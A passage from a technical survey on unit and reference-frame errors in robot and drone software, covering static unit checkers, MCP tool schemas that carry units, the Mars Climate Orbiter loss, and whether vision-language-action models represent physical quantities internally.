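Taylor and colleagues explain the scale factor with a known bug in ArduPilot, a widely used drone firmware. A function predicts the vertical gap between the drone and an obstacle after a given time. It calculates

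(difference in position − difference in velocity × time) ÷ 100

The positions are in centimetres and the velocities in metres per second. The programmer divided by 100 to convert the answer to metres, but the subtraction had already mixed the two units. Suppose the obstacle is 10 metres above the drone and the gap closes by 2 metres each second. After 4 seconds the gap should be 2 metres, but the function calculates (1,000 − 2 × 4) ÷ 100 = 9.92 metres, so the firmware can miss an approaching collision.

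A checker that looks only at dimensions accepts this code. Position has the dimension of length, and velocity multiplied by time also gives a length, so the subtraction looks valid. Phys would accept it too, because it treats centimetres and metres as the same unit. SA4U derives these constraints:

- The difference in position has scale −2 and unit metre.
- The difference in velocity has scale 0 and unit metre per second.
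- The time has scale 0 and unit second.
- Velocity × time therefore has scale 0 + 0 = 0 and unit metre.
- The subtraction requires both sides to have the same type, so −2 must equal 0.

Z3 finds that no assignment of types satisfies the last constraint. The same method would distinguish litres a second from litres a minute, which differ by a factor of 60, or about 1.78 on the logarithmic scale.

SA4U found 14 previously unknown errors in ArduPilot and PX4, another drone firmware. The paper's table marks 12 of them as involving a frame (13 according to its text) and only two as a confusion between units of the same dimension. In one of those two, a driver failed to convert milliseconds to microseconds. In a typical frame error, ArduPilot received a message with the angle to an obstacle and assumed that the angle was relative to the drone's body, although the message could have used another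 frame. After consulting ArduPilot's developers, the researchers wrote a patch that rejects messages in other frames.

Times can also have frames. An ArduPilot function accepted timestamps that counted from either the drone's start-up or the beginning of 1970, and treated both the same way. The simulated flight showed that a variable inside the function counted from start-up, but the message definition allowed both origins, so Z3 found a contradiction. ArduPilot's developers confirmed this bug but had not settled on a fix when the paper appeared. PX4's developers confirmed another bug and accepted the researchers' patch. The paper doesn't describe responses to the other 11.

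SA4U also detected five of six known bugs, which the researchers chose because they could still build the old firmware. To estimate false alarms, they examined the reports for five randomly chosen files. Of the 32 reports, 20 were true positives, including duplicates.

| Checker | Source of the missing types | Separates metres from centimetres | Checks frames | Reports judged real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
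| Phriky-units | Library interfaces | No | No | 40 of 46 with high confidence, 64 of 171 with low |
| Phys | Library interfaces, names and operations | No | No | 85.3%, in 90 files |
| PhysFrame | ROS conventions and functions | No | Yes | 154 of 190 |
| SA4U | Message definitions and simulated flights | Yes | Yes | 20 of 32, in five files |

Each team judged its own checker's reports on different code, so these figures can't be used to rank the checkers. Nobody knows how many errors the code contained, so the number each checker missed is also unknown. In the one direct comparison for Phys, Taylor and colleagues gave it the MAVLink units and ran it on the same firmware, and it found none of the 14 new bugs.

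Even a perfect unit and frame checker would cover only some of the unstated assumptions in robot software. *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (Canelas, Schmerl and colleagues, 2024) sorted 228 questions from a ROS forum into 50 types of configuration error. Existing tools addressed units and frames, but 27 of the 50 types had no tool. In one case, a component waited for data under the name `imu/data` while another sent it as `imu_data`, so the data never arrived.

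### Programs written by AI agents

A checker can analyse a program without knowing whether a person or an AI agent wrote it, as long as the code contains the evidence the checker needs. *Code as Policies* (2022), an early demonstration of language models writing robot programs, includes commands such as `robot.set_velocity(x=0.1, y=0, z=0)`. A library annotation could establish that the function expects metres a second, but not that the model used that unit when it generated the values. Another, practical obstacle is that this example is in Python, while all four checkers analyse C or C++.

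Calculations leave more evidence than constants. Suppose an agent writes this program for the tank, where the level is in litres and the pump expects litres a minute and minutes:

`flow = (950 - read_level()) / 600`

`run_pump(flow, 10)`

The agent divided by 600 because ten minutes is 600 seconds. With 800 litres in the tank, the calculated flow is 0.25 litres a second. The pump delivers 0.25 litres a minute instead, so it adds only 2.5 litres in ten minutes. Under its rules, Phriky-units could give at most a low-confidence report here, because 600 has no known unit.

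If the agent stores the 600 in a variable called `duration_seconds`, the name supplies the missing unit. A checker like Phys would still accept the program, because it ignores the difference between seconds and minutes. SA4U's types would distinguish the two, but SA4U doesn't use variable names and ignores variables that the program writes only once. Catching this error would require combining SA4U's types with the name clues from Phys, which Taylor and colleagues list as future work.

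It is unclear how often agents make such errors, because studies of AI-written code mostly count other things. The largest, *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), analysed 86,726 programs from seven language models, but only programs that failed to compile or crashed, so it excludes silent unit errors like the one in the tank program above. It does report that the models often left out basic input checks, which matters for machines because such a check might stop an impossible value.

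Other work suggests that silent errors become more important as models improve. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026) tested models on writing programs for quantum physics problems. Weaker models often produced code that didn't run, while stronger models mainly struggled to get the science right. Showing a model the results of running its code helped, but mostly in the first five rounds. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) adds that scientists may not notice when a model changes a parameter to an unreasonable value. It also notes that there is no clear baseline for errors in scientific code, so it is hard to tell whether models make the problem worse.

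*Forgetful Large Language Models* (2023) found that the most common errors in robot programs written by three early models were factual errors and "physical" errors, which make a program fail during execution. It did not single out units. Some indirect evidence suggests that checkers designed for human mistakes will also catch models' mistakes. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), seven models completed code where programmers had previously made errors, and 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones. But those models are now old, and the figure covers bugs in general.

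None of these studies gives a rate for unit or frame errors, so the false-alarm figures for Phriky-units, Phys, PhysFrame and SA4U also remain untested on agents' code. The probabilities in Phys, for instance, come from experiments with human-written ROS programs, and a model might name its variables more reliably or less reliably than people do.

### Language models as annotators

Language models might also help supply the missing units. Ore and colleagues annotated the ROS libraries using documentation, comments, names and the way code used each variable. A language model can process all of these, so it could propose units for a new library in much less than three or four days. There appear to be few published tests of how accurately models do this, and the work on the four checkers includes none.

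Until such tests exist, it would be safer to treat a model's answer as Phys treats a variable name, as a clue that other evidence can outweigh, especially when the same model writes the program and the annotations. If it wrongly infers that the pump takes litres a second, it may assign that unit to both the flow and the pump's interface. The program would then be consistent but wrong. The manufacturer's documentation or a simulated run could expose the error, because neither depends on the model's inference.

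An agent could instead declare units in its programs from the start, as the developers of CORSIKA 8 did. Annotating code would be less of an obstacle for a model than for a person. The compiler would also report a mismatch with the pump's declared units as an error that the agent could read and correct, whereas the faulty tank program runs without any message.

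## How can an agent's tool calls be given checkable units?

A checker can examine the calculations in a program written by an agent, whereas a tool call such as run_pump(15, 10) contains only two finished numbers. The tool's schema describes those numbers, but the usual schema language cannot check their units. A tool's designer can solve this by making the unit part of the argument. The server that receives the call can then test the dimension, convert the value and return the reason for any refusal to the agent.

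### What a schema checks

Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server publishes each tool's name, a description in prose and an input schema. The schema uses JSON Schema, a language for describing data in the JSON text format. A schema for the pump might look like this:

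```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "flow": {
      "type": "number",
      "minimum": 0,
      "maximum": 60,
      "description": "Flow in litres per minute"
    },
    "duration": {
      "type": "number",
      "minimum": 0,
      "description": "Running time in minutes"
    }
  },
  "required": ["flow", "duration"]
}
```

If the agent sends run_pump(flow: 15, duration: 10), a validator confirms that both required arguments are present and that the flow is a number between 0 and 60. The call would also pass if the agent had meant gallons or had copied the 15 from a pressure gauge, because the unit appears only in the description, which the validator doesn't interpret. In MCP's own weather example, the temperature is likewise a number whose unit appears only in its description, "Temperature in celsius".

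*JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2020) defines the keywords that a validator enforces. For numbers, these cover the type, the upper and lower limits, and whether the value is a multiple of another number. The standard formats, such as dates and email addresses, apply only to text. One of them is for durations and represents ten minutes as "PT10M", which includes the unit. But validators don't enforce formats by default, so the pump's server would have to do its own check of the text.

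A designer could add a custom keyword, such as "unit": "L/min", to the flow field. Under IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026), a validator treats a keyword it doesn't recognise as an annotation, which the agent can read but which doesn't affect which calls pass. *JSON Structure* (Vasters, 2026) proposes standard unit keywords for a separate schema language. Software that supports these keywords must use the unit to interpret, convert or display a value. However, the keywords don't change the basic validation, and the message still contains the number 15 without a unit.

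An agent might add "unit": "gal/min" to its call. The schema above would accept this, because JSON Schema allows extra fields unless the designer forbids them. A server that ignores the extra field would then run the pump at 15 litres a minute instead of 15 gallons.

### A unit lost between two programs

A unit can go missing when one program passes data to another, even if each program uses units consistently. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, this way in September 1999. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to a file that one ground program wrote and another read.

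The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels and regularly fired small thrusters to remove the momentum that built up in the wheels. Each firing also changed the spacecraft's course slightly. A program called SM_FORCES wrote the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) to a file, which navigation software used to estimate the trajectory. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES wrote pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so an impulse of 44.5 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 10. The spacecraft's own software did the same calculation correctly in metric units.

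A unit checker could have found each ground program consistent, unless someone had also annotated the file's contents in both programs. Checking the format didn't help either. Format errors kept the navigation team from using the files for the first four months of the flight. Engineers had fixed the format by April 1999, but the files contained the wrong numbers.

Within a week the data showed signs of a problem. The thrusters pushed mainly at right angles to the line between the spacecraft and Earth, so the team's Doppler measurements couldn't reveal the full effect. Team members discussed the discrepancies by email instead of reporting them through the formal system.

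The spacecraft was meant to pass 226 kilometres above Mars at its closest. In the final week the estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before the engine burn it was as low as 110. The spacecraft could have survived at 80 kilometres, but calculations made after the loss, with the correct units, put its closest approach at 57.

The investigators also listed eight contributing causes, including thin staffing and inadequate training, so a unit label would not have fixed everything. Labelling each value as pound-seconds would have let the navigation software convert it, but the label would have had to come from the code that did the calculation. If a programmer had labelled the file "newton-seconds" because the specification required it, the software would have accepted the same wrong numbers.

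### Where devices already state their units

To convert a command, a tool server has to know which unit the device expects. Some interfaces publish this information.

OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data with industrial equipment, attaches properties to each variable. The EngineeringUnits property gives the unit. Two others give the range of values likely in normal operation and the range the instrument can return, as defined in Unified Automation's *NET Based OPC UA Client/Server SDK 3.1.1.506*. The variable's type determines which of these properties a device must supply. In the OPC Foundation's basic analogue type, all of them are optional. An OPC Foundation definition from an older edition makes the normal range compulsory for AnalogItemType but leaves the unit optional. The OPC Foundation's *AnalogUnitRangeType* builds on AnalogItemType and makes the unit compulsory too, so it is the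 one to ask a pump supplier for.

Beckhoff's *AnalogItemType*, from a maker of industrial controllers, gives an example similar to the water tank, in which a variable called fillLevel has the unit code 20529, for percent. Software would need the tank's capacity to convert a reading of 80 to 800 litres. Another setting determines what happens when a program writes a value outside the range. The latest edition of the standard's data-access part, IEC's *OPC unified architecture* (2025), also covers a model of quantities, which could help to distinguish torque from energy, since the two have the same dimension.

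OPC UA stores the unit separately from the variable's value, so a program that writes a new flow still sends a plain number. SenML, a format for sensor readings, can put the unit in the same record as the value. IANA's unit registry, *Sensor Measurement Lists (SenML)*, gives a main unit, a scale and an offset for each secondary unit, so software can convert a value by multiplying it by the scale and adding the offset. For minutes, the main unit is the second, the scale is 60 and the offset is 0. According to the standard on the RFC Editor's site, version 10 of SenML doesn't allow secondary units, so a sender has to convert values to the main units first.

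Drones and robots mostly rely on shared documents to define units. MAVLink's definition files state the unit of each field, usually metres for a distance but sometimes centimetres, and ROS uses SI units by default. ROS messages can also name a frame of reference, but programmers often leave the name out. Missing frame names accounted for 92 of PhysFrame's 190 reports.

Modbus, an older protocol that many pumps and meters still use, provides no units. It stores settings in 16-bit registers, each holding a whole number from 0 to 65,535, and the manufacturer's manual explains what the number means. Suppose the manual for the tank's pump says a register holds the flow in tenths of a litre a minute. The correct setting for 15 litres a minute is then 150. If the server writes 15, the pump delivers 1.5 litres a minute and adds 15 litres in ten minutes instead of 150. An engineer has to copy the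 unit and scale from the manual into the server, and can test them by pumping water into a measured container.

### A tool call with a unit

Once the server knows the pump's unit, it can require the agent to send a flow in this form:

```json
{ "value": 15, "unit": "L/min" }
```

Suppose the pump's software expects litres a second. The server processes the call in six steps:

1. **Form.** It checks that the argument has a numerical value and a unit, and no other fields.
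2. **Parsing.** It turns the unit into a scale and a list of exponents. A litre is 0.001 cubic metres and a minute is 60 seconds, so L/min has the scale 0.001 ÷ 60 and the exponents (3, 0, −1) for length, mass and time.
3. **Dimension.** It compares these exponents with those of a flow. They match. A pressure in bar would fail here.
4. **Conversion.** It multiplies the value by the scale of the agent's unit and divides by the scale of the pump's unit: 15 × (0.001 ÷ 60) ÷ 0.001 = 0.25 litres a second.
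5. **Range.** It compares 0.25 with the pump's maximum, which is 1 litre a second.
6. **Reply.** It sends 0.25 to the pump, or returns an error if any test has failed.

Units need careful parsing because mL and ML differ only in a capital letter, but a megalitre is a billion millilitres. Vasters's draft therefore requires the case-sensitive form of UCUM, a standard set of unit codes. Gallons are also ambiguous. The pump can deliver 15 US gallons a minute but not 15 imperial gallons, which are 68.2 litres. A server that receives "gal/min" should ask which gallon is meant rather than guess. MCP lets it pause the call to do this, for example by showing the operator a form.

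A position also needs a frame. Suppose a second tool, fill_to, takes a water level, and the agent sends 0.05 metres with the frame "below_lid". The tank is a metre tall, so the server subtracts 0.05 from 1 and gets a height of 0.95 metres above the floor, or 950 litres. Without the frame, the server couldn't distinguish this level from 0.05 metres above the floor. The flow in run_pump doesn't need a frame because the pump moves water in only one direction.

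If the server accepts only a few units, the schema can do some of this work. A change described in Model Context Protocol's *JSON Schema 2020-12* lets input schemas use keywords such as oneOf, which lists several alternatives and requires a call to match exactly one. The Agentic AI Foundation uses the example of a bank tool that must not mix the details of an internal transfer with those of a wire transfer. For the pump, the alternatives could be:

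- L/min, with a maximum of 60
- L/s, with a maximum of 1
- US gallons a minute, with a maximum of 15.85

An ordinary validator would then reject both 3 bar and 15 litres a second. The server would still have to convert the values that pass.

### Errors the agent can act on

MCP has two kinds of error. Protocol errors cover problems such as an unknown tool, which a model is less likely to be able to fix. Tool execution errors cover problems such as an out-of-range value, and the client software should pass these to the model so that it can correct the call. If the agent enters 3 bar in the flow field, a useful message would be: "Bar is a unit of pressure. This field needs a volume per time, such as L/min. The pump has not started." Without the last sentence, the agent might assume that some water has already entered the tank.

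The six faulty commands turn out as follows when the agent labels its numbers correctly:

| Case | Flow the agent sends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A pressure in the flow field | 3 bar | The server rejects it |
| 2. Pump expects litres a second | 15 L/min | The server sends 0.25, and the pump delivers 15 L/min |
| 3. Pump expects US gallons a minute | 15 L/min | The server sends 3.96, and the pump delivers 15 L/min |
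| 4. Too much water | 30 L/min | The server accepts it, and the tank overflows |
| 5. The same, with a faulty level sensor | 30 L/min | The server accepts it, and the tank overflows |
| 6. A sound command nobody wanted | 15 L/min | The server accepts it |

In cases 2 and 3 the server carries out the command as the agent meant it, so it doesn't need to reject either one. The agent doesn't have to know the pump's unit. Cases 4 to 6 pass because their units were correct.

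### Simpler designs

A designer could instead fix one unit for each field and put it in the field's name, as in `flow_litres_per_minute`. This needs no parser, and the agent sees the unit whenever it fills in the field. But the agent has to do any conversion itself. If the recommended flow in a manual is 4 US gallons a minute, the agent should send 15.1. If it sends 4 instead, the server can't detect the error. When the argument includes a unit, the agent can copy "4 US gallons a minute" and ordinary code can convert it. Mars Climate Orbiter's interface also fixed one unit for each value, and it failed because nothing enforced the rule.

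If each quantity has its own tool, such as set_flow or set_pressure, the name of the call shows which quantity the agent chose to set. Each tool can have its own limits, and an operator can forbid one without forbidding the other. But an agent can still read 3 from a pressure gauge and pass it to set_flow.

Constrained decoding works earlier, while the model is still writing the call. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and gives each possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding sets the probability to zero for every token that would break a chosen grammar, then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1. The grammar can guarantee that every flow has a number and a permitted unit.

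Restricting the model's output with a grammar can also hide a mistake. Suppose each unit is one token, and a model that has written "15" gives a probability of 0.6 to US gallons a minute, 0.3 to litres a minute and 0.1 to everything else. If the grammar allows both units, their probabilities become 0.67 and 0.33. If it allows only litres a minute, the probability of that unit becomes 1 and the output is always 15 litres a minute. Without the grammar, the model would probably have written gallons, which the server could have converted. A better grammar would accept the common units of every quantity, as well as "unknown", and leave any rejection to the server.

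### A unit label is a claim

None of these designs can show that a number belongs with its unit, because the agent supplies both. In case 1, an agent that mistakes the pressure gauge for a flow meter will send 3 litres a minute. The dimension is right and the flow is within the pump's range, so the call passes.

Error messages can make this worse. If the server rejects 3 bar and explains that it needs litres a minute, the agent may send 3 again, labelled as litres a minute. Unit conversion can't turn a pressure into a flow, so if the number stays the same while its dimension changes, the server can refuse the second call and ask the operator.

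The interface specifications set out which calls a server should accept, but contain no measurements of how often language models choose the wrong unit. Counting malformed calls wouldn't provide that figure, because "3 L/min" is well formed even when the unit is wrong. A direct test could give a model readings and manuals in mixed units, with a known correct command for each task. It would need to count wrong labels separately from wrong conversions, since converting on the server prevents only wrong conversions.

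tianpan.co's *Your Tool Schema Validates Types Not Units* (2026), a blog post, argues that models are prone to these errors because their training data contain conflicting conventions. In code for the payment company Stripe, an amount of 100 means one dollar, while in other code it means a hundred. This is a plausible explanation, but it doesn't establish an error rate.

Task completion rates could also be misleading. Model Context Protocol's *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* argues that showing validation errors to models would significantly improve task completion. But an agent can get its call accepted by changing a pressure of 3 bar to a flow rate of 3 litres a minute, so a test has to check the resulting command as well as whether the agent finished.

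### Making the label harder to get wrong

The server could state the converted command before acting on it. MCP already advises client software to show a tool's inputs to the user, but those are the agent's numbers before conversion. The pump's designer could split the tool in two. The first, prepare_pump, would return an identifier and a summary such as "3 litres a minute for 10 minutes adds 30 litres". The second, start_pump, would accept only that identifier. MCP's specification describes such identifiers, which it calls handles, for things like shopping baskets. A pump's handles should expire quickly because the water level may change.

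The total in the summary is more useful than the flow rate. Three litres a minute looks ordinary, but an operator who knows that the tank needs 150 litres can see that a total of 30 is wrong. If neither the operator nor the agent has an independent figure to compare with the total, repeating the command does little to reveal an error.

A stronger method is to have the agent refer to sensor readings instead of copying them. When the agent reads a gauge, the server can store the value, unit, sensor and time under a handle such as `reading_17`, which the agent then puts in its next call. If `reading_17` is a pressure and the agent uses it as a flow rate, the server rejects the call. The agent can't relabel the reading, because the unit comes from the sensor's configuration.

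That configuration can be wrong, as with the Modbus register that holds tenths of a litre a minute. An independent measurement can reveal such errors. Mars Climate Orbiter routinely calculated the velocity changes from its thrusters and sent them to Earth. The investigators concluded that comparing these figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the unit error. For the tank, the server could compare the commanded flow with the rise in the water level. Handles also don't help with numbers that come from an operator's message or a manual, because the agent still has to copy those.

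The agent's calculation is another place where units can get lost. The server can ask for the calculation itself, with units, instead of its result. If `reading_18` is the tank's level of 800 litres, the agent could send:

flow = (950 L − reading_18) ÷ 600 s

The server calculates a rate of 0.25 litres a second and converts it to the pump's unit. The faulty program in the previous section did the same division without units, and the pump added only 2.5 litres. Here the 600 is stored with its unit, seconds, so the pump receives the right command. If the agent used the pressure reading by mistake, the subtraction would fail, because the server can't subtract a pressure from a volume. A listing on Glama, a directory of tool servers, describes a server that already offers formulas with typed dimensions and labels for different kinds of quantity.

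The agent can still choose the wrong formula or constant. Suppose it calculates the flow rate by dividing 150 litres by 300 seconds, but runs the pump for 600 seconds. The rate is 0.5 litres a second, or 30 litres a minute. The units are correct and the pump can deliver that rate, but it adds 300 litres to a tank with room for 200.

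## Do AI models represent physical units internally?

A model writes a tool call as text, so a server can require a unit with every number. But the neural network that produces the text computes with long lists of numbers that aren't labeled with what they measure. Researchers have still found magnitudes, positions and traces of units in those lists, so it's worth asking whether a plausibility check could rely on them.

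### Why activations have no types

An activation is a number that a network computes on the way from its input to its output. Much of the work consists of multiplying numbers by learned weights and adding the results. Suppose a network for the water tank takes in a volume of 800 litres and a time of 10 minutes, and computes

h = 0.01 × 800 + 0.2 × 10 = 10

If the weights are plain numbers, this adds litres to minutes. F# would reject the line, but the network runs it without an error.

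We can make the sum valid for any inputs by giving the weights whatever units it needs. For example, if 0.01 is "per litre" and 0.2 is "per minute", both products are dimensionless and can be added. An inference algorithm like Kennedy's would therefore never find a contradiction in such a sum, so it couldn't detect any errors there.

Other operations restrict which units can be assigned to activations. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use the exponential function, which makes sense only for a dimensionless number. The simplest consistent assignment therefore treats every activation as dimensionless. The whole network would then pass a type checker, but the result would not show which activations track length and which track time.

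A sound type system needs declared units for the inputs and outputs, a rule for each operation, and a fixed meaning for each value in between. Engineers can declare the units, and Griffioen's types for vectors and matrices with mixed units supply many of the rules, but a neural network's intermediate values lack the fixed meanings. A programmer gives each variable a meaning and writes code that respects it. Training only adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data, so one activation may respond to several quantities, and further training may change which ones. SA4U's method of deducing a variable's unit from a simulated flight relies on the variable having a unit, which may not be true of an activation.

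### How a robot policy's output becomes a movement

The clearest case is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *OpenVLA* (2024), which describes a widely used open model with 7 billion parameters, each command has seven parts. As a rule, three of them change the position of the robot's hand, three change its rotation and one sets the gripper. The software decodes each part as follows:

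1. The model outputs a token that stands for one of 256 bins. OpenVLA's developers reused the 256 rarest tokens in the vocabulary of its language model, Llama 2.
2. The software replaces the token with the centre of its bin, a number z between −1 and 1.
3. It looks up two statistics of the training data for that part of the command, the 1st percentile (low) and the 99th percentile (high).
4. It converts z into a physical quantity.

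The formula for step 4 appears in Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FAN*, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

movement = low + (z + 1) ÷ 2 × (high − low)

The same network output, 0.5, moves the hand different distances depending on the range of the training movements. If they ranged from −50 to 50 mm, the hand moves −50 + 0.75 × 100 = 25 mm. If they ranged from −20 to 20 mm, it moves −20 + 0.75 × 40 = 10 mm.

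The scaling convention matters as much as the range. Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, gives the formula for outputs scaled from 0 (the low end of the range) to 1 (the high end). *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025) also lists scaling by the mean and standard deviation.

| Convention | Statistics of the training data | Movement for an output of 0.5 |
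|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −50 to 50 mm | 25 mm |
| −1 to 1 | −20 to 20 mm | 10 mm |
| −1 to 1 | −10 to 50 mm | 35 mm |
| 0 to 1 | −50 to 50 mm | 0 mm |
| Standard deviations from the mean | mean 0, standard deviation 30 mm | 15 mm |

The quantity can differ too. The arms Hong and colleagues used take changes in joint angle as commands, so for them an output of 0.5 would be a rotation.

Newer policies have changed the form of the output more than the statistics used to scale it. FAST, a later method of making action tokens, compresses a whole sequence of movements at once, but its first step is still scaling by the same two percentiles, according to *TokenPB* (2026). The policies π0 and π0.5 produce continuous numbers by flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into a movement. *Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that these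 designs also generally depend on the dataset's statistics. *Dynin-Robotics* (2026) describes a recent policy whose first released version still uses 256 bins, with ranges computed separately for each source of data.

### The wrong statistics

Mismatched statistics can reverse a movement. Suppose one dataset has a range of −10 to 50 mm, with upward movements positive. When that range is scaled to −1 to 1, a rise of 5 mm becomes −0.5 because it is below the midpoint of 20 mm. Software that decodes −0.5 with a range of −20 to 20 mm lowers the hand by 10 mm. Duan and colleagues describe such a reversal between two real datasets, Bridge and Berkeley-UR5.

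Tai measured the effect in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. He converted recorded demonstrations into normalised numbers, decoded them with the statistics of a closely related dataset, and replayed the movements. In one group of tasks, successes fell from 28 out of 28 to 2. In another, they fell from 28 to 0 with each of four substitute sets of statistics. The test used no learned policy, so a model's mistakes can't explain the failures.

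He also proposes a check that needs neither the model nor the robot. It decodes a sample of normalised actions twice, once with the intended statistics and once with those in the deployed software, and reports how far apart the results are. The check can show that the statistics differ, but not how large a difference is safe. With one substitute set of statistics, only 0.4% of the replayed frames shifted by more than 0.2, Tai's reporting threshold, but only 5 of 28 demonstrations succeeded.

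Hong and colleagues found a similar problem on real arms. They trained π0.5 on four different series of five tasks, one task at a time. When training used each task's own statistics but the robot decoded every task with the first task's, the average final score was 25.9 out of 100. With a single set of statistics, taken from eight calibration recordings and then frozen, the average was 95.3.

The decoding software therefore determines the physical type of an output of 0.5. That software is ordinary code, so engineers can record the statistics with their unit, frame and source, and prevent the robot from starting if the statistics don't match the model.

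### Finding physical quantities inside a network

Even without declared types, activations can contain physical information. Researchers usually look for it with a linear probe. They run the network on many inputs for which the true quantity is known, save the activations, and fit a weighted sum of them to predict the quantity. They then test the probe on inputs not used in the fitting. A common score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions only as accurate as always guessing the average.

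In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) probed OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and a version of π0 that uses FAST. The probes recovered information about the robot's state and movements from both kinds of design, though their accuracy varied with the model, the dataset and the quantity being predicted. Movements were generally harder to predict than state. π0.5 had the highest average R² on two of the three datasets.

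π0.5 receives the robot's own joint or hand readings as input, so a probe may simply recover those readings. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that, within a scene, hand position is already readable from the first layer. In the part of the network that generates movements, the position occupies three dimensions, but as a stretched copy of real space. A centimetre sideways and a centimetre upwards can correspond to different distances inside the network. The probe's fitted weights undo the stretching, so the millimetres in its output come from the researcher's labels.

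Language models also carry information about the size of numbers. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) and *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) both fit probes to the base-2 logarithm of a number in the text. On that scale, an error of 1 means the estimate is out by a factor of two. Such a probe wouldn't distinguish 15 litres from 15 bar, because its target value is about 3.9 for both.

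There is less work on units. *Masked Measurement Prediction* (2021) trained a model to fill in missing numbers and units in text, and found that feet, yards and miles formed a cluster on a plot of the model's internal representation. That suggests the model grouped related units, though it doesn't show that the model could convert between them.

### How language models compare quantities

A more direct test comes from Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. They gave seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The right answer depends on the sum of two differences, here in base-10 logarithms:

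- The numbers favour 110 cm: log 110 − log 1.2 ≈ 1.96.
- The units favour 1.2 m: log 0.01 − log 1 = −2.

The sum is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. The models were accurate when the two lengths or masses were far apart and much less accurate when they were close.

A program that converts both lengths to metres would not have this difficulty, so Sasaki and colleagues tested whether the models relied on rough cues, such as which number is bigger and which unit is bigger. For one 4-billion-parameter model comparing metric lengths, a formula built from these cues predicted which answer the model preferred, and by how much, with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.69 for the true difference in length. When the lengths differed by a factor of less than about 1.6, the R² was 0.75 for the formula and 0.02 for the true difference.

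The researchers then replaced two parts of the model's activations. The new values for the part associated with the number difference came from a second question, and those for the part associated with the unit difference came from a third. The model's answer tended to change as the two new differences predicted. Similar replacements based on the two lengths in a common unit also had some effect, but the lengths predicted the changes less well.

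So these models represent something like a unit's scale, but they use it as a cue that the number can outweigh. In a type system, a large number can never make up for a wrong unit. The study covers only immediate answers about length and mass. A model that writes out its reasoning could convert the units step by step, but Sasaki and colleagues leave such models to future work.

### Information that doesn't control the action

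A probe can recover a quantity from the activations even if the network's later layers don't use it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four robot policies, including π0.5, by keeping the scene the same and changing the instruction to name a different object within reach. Linear probes could accurately recover the newly named object from the activations, but the robot went for the old object in 86.5% to 98.3% of simulated trials, depending on the policy. The two policies they tried on real robots did the same in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials.

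The policies did respond to language. When the researchers replaced the instruction with a random sentence, success fell in every group of tasks, in one case from 97.5% to 4.0%. The new object's name had some influence on the calculation but rarely decided where the arm went. This experiment concerned objects, but a similar gap for units would be easy to miss because most tests count only completed tasks.

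A probe can also appear to read one quantity while reading another that changes with it. If every recording of the tank starts at 800 litres and the pump always adds 15 litres a minute, a probe that appears to read the water level could be reading the elapsed time. It would then fail when the pump ran at another speed. A probe may also stop working after the model is fine-tuned, because the model's activations can change. Jiang and colleagues found that activations that had grouped by object grouped more by scene after fine-tuning.

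Interventions give better evidence that a model uses a representation, because they change an activation and observe the result. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) found groups of components in OpenVLA associated with "fast" and "slow". Switching on the fast groups in simulation moved the robot's hand 27.73% further on average than switching on the slow ones. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes a way to test whether activations carry an object's identity or its location. The method transfers activations from one run to another and checks whether the arm reaches for the same object wherever it now stands, as it should if they carry identity, or for the same place regardless of what is there, as it should if they carry location.

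Buurmeijer and colleagues steer the robot by making the smallest change to the activations that brings a probe's reading within a chosen range. If a probe estimates the tank's flow as 3a + 4b from two activations that both equal 10, it reads 70 litres a minute. To bring the reading down to the limit of 60, the method lowers a by 1.2 and b by 1.6. In tests with π0.5, in simulation and on a real arm, this kind of steering kept the robot within its constraints more often and added about 1% to the computing time.

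But the method guarantees only the probe's reading. The real flow depends on everything the network does afterwards, so a pump could still receive a command for 70. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proves that an ideal policy could hold several physical quantities in a form that linear probes read exactly, but training doesn't ensure that a real policy will.

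### Building dimensions into a model

Another approach, called units-equivariant learning, is to design the network so that its answers can't depend on the choice of units. Rescaling the inputs to new units must rescale the output by the matching factor, which is the property Kennedy proved for well-typed programs.

The simplest way to achieve it is to make the inputs dimensionless with the Pi theorem, also known as the Buckingham Pi theorem. The theorem gives the number of independent dimensionless ratios in a problem, which is the number of quantities minus the number of independent dimensions among them. Suppose a network has to predict the tank's contents from four quantities: the present volume, the flow, the duration and the capacity. They involve two independent dimensions, volume and time, so two ratios are enough:

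- present volume ÷ capacity = 800 ÷ 1,000 = 0.8
- flow × duration ÷ capacity = 15 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.15

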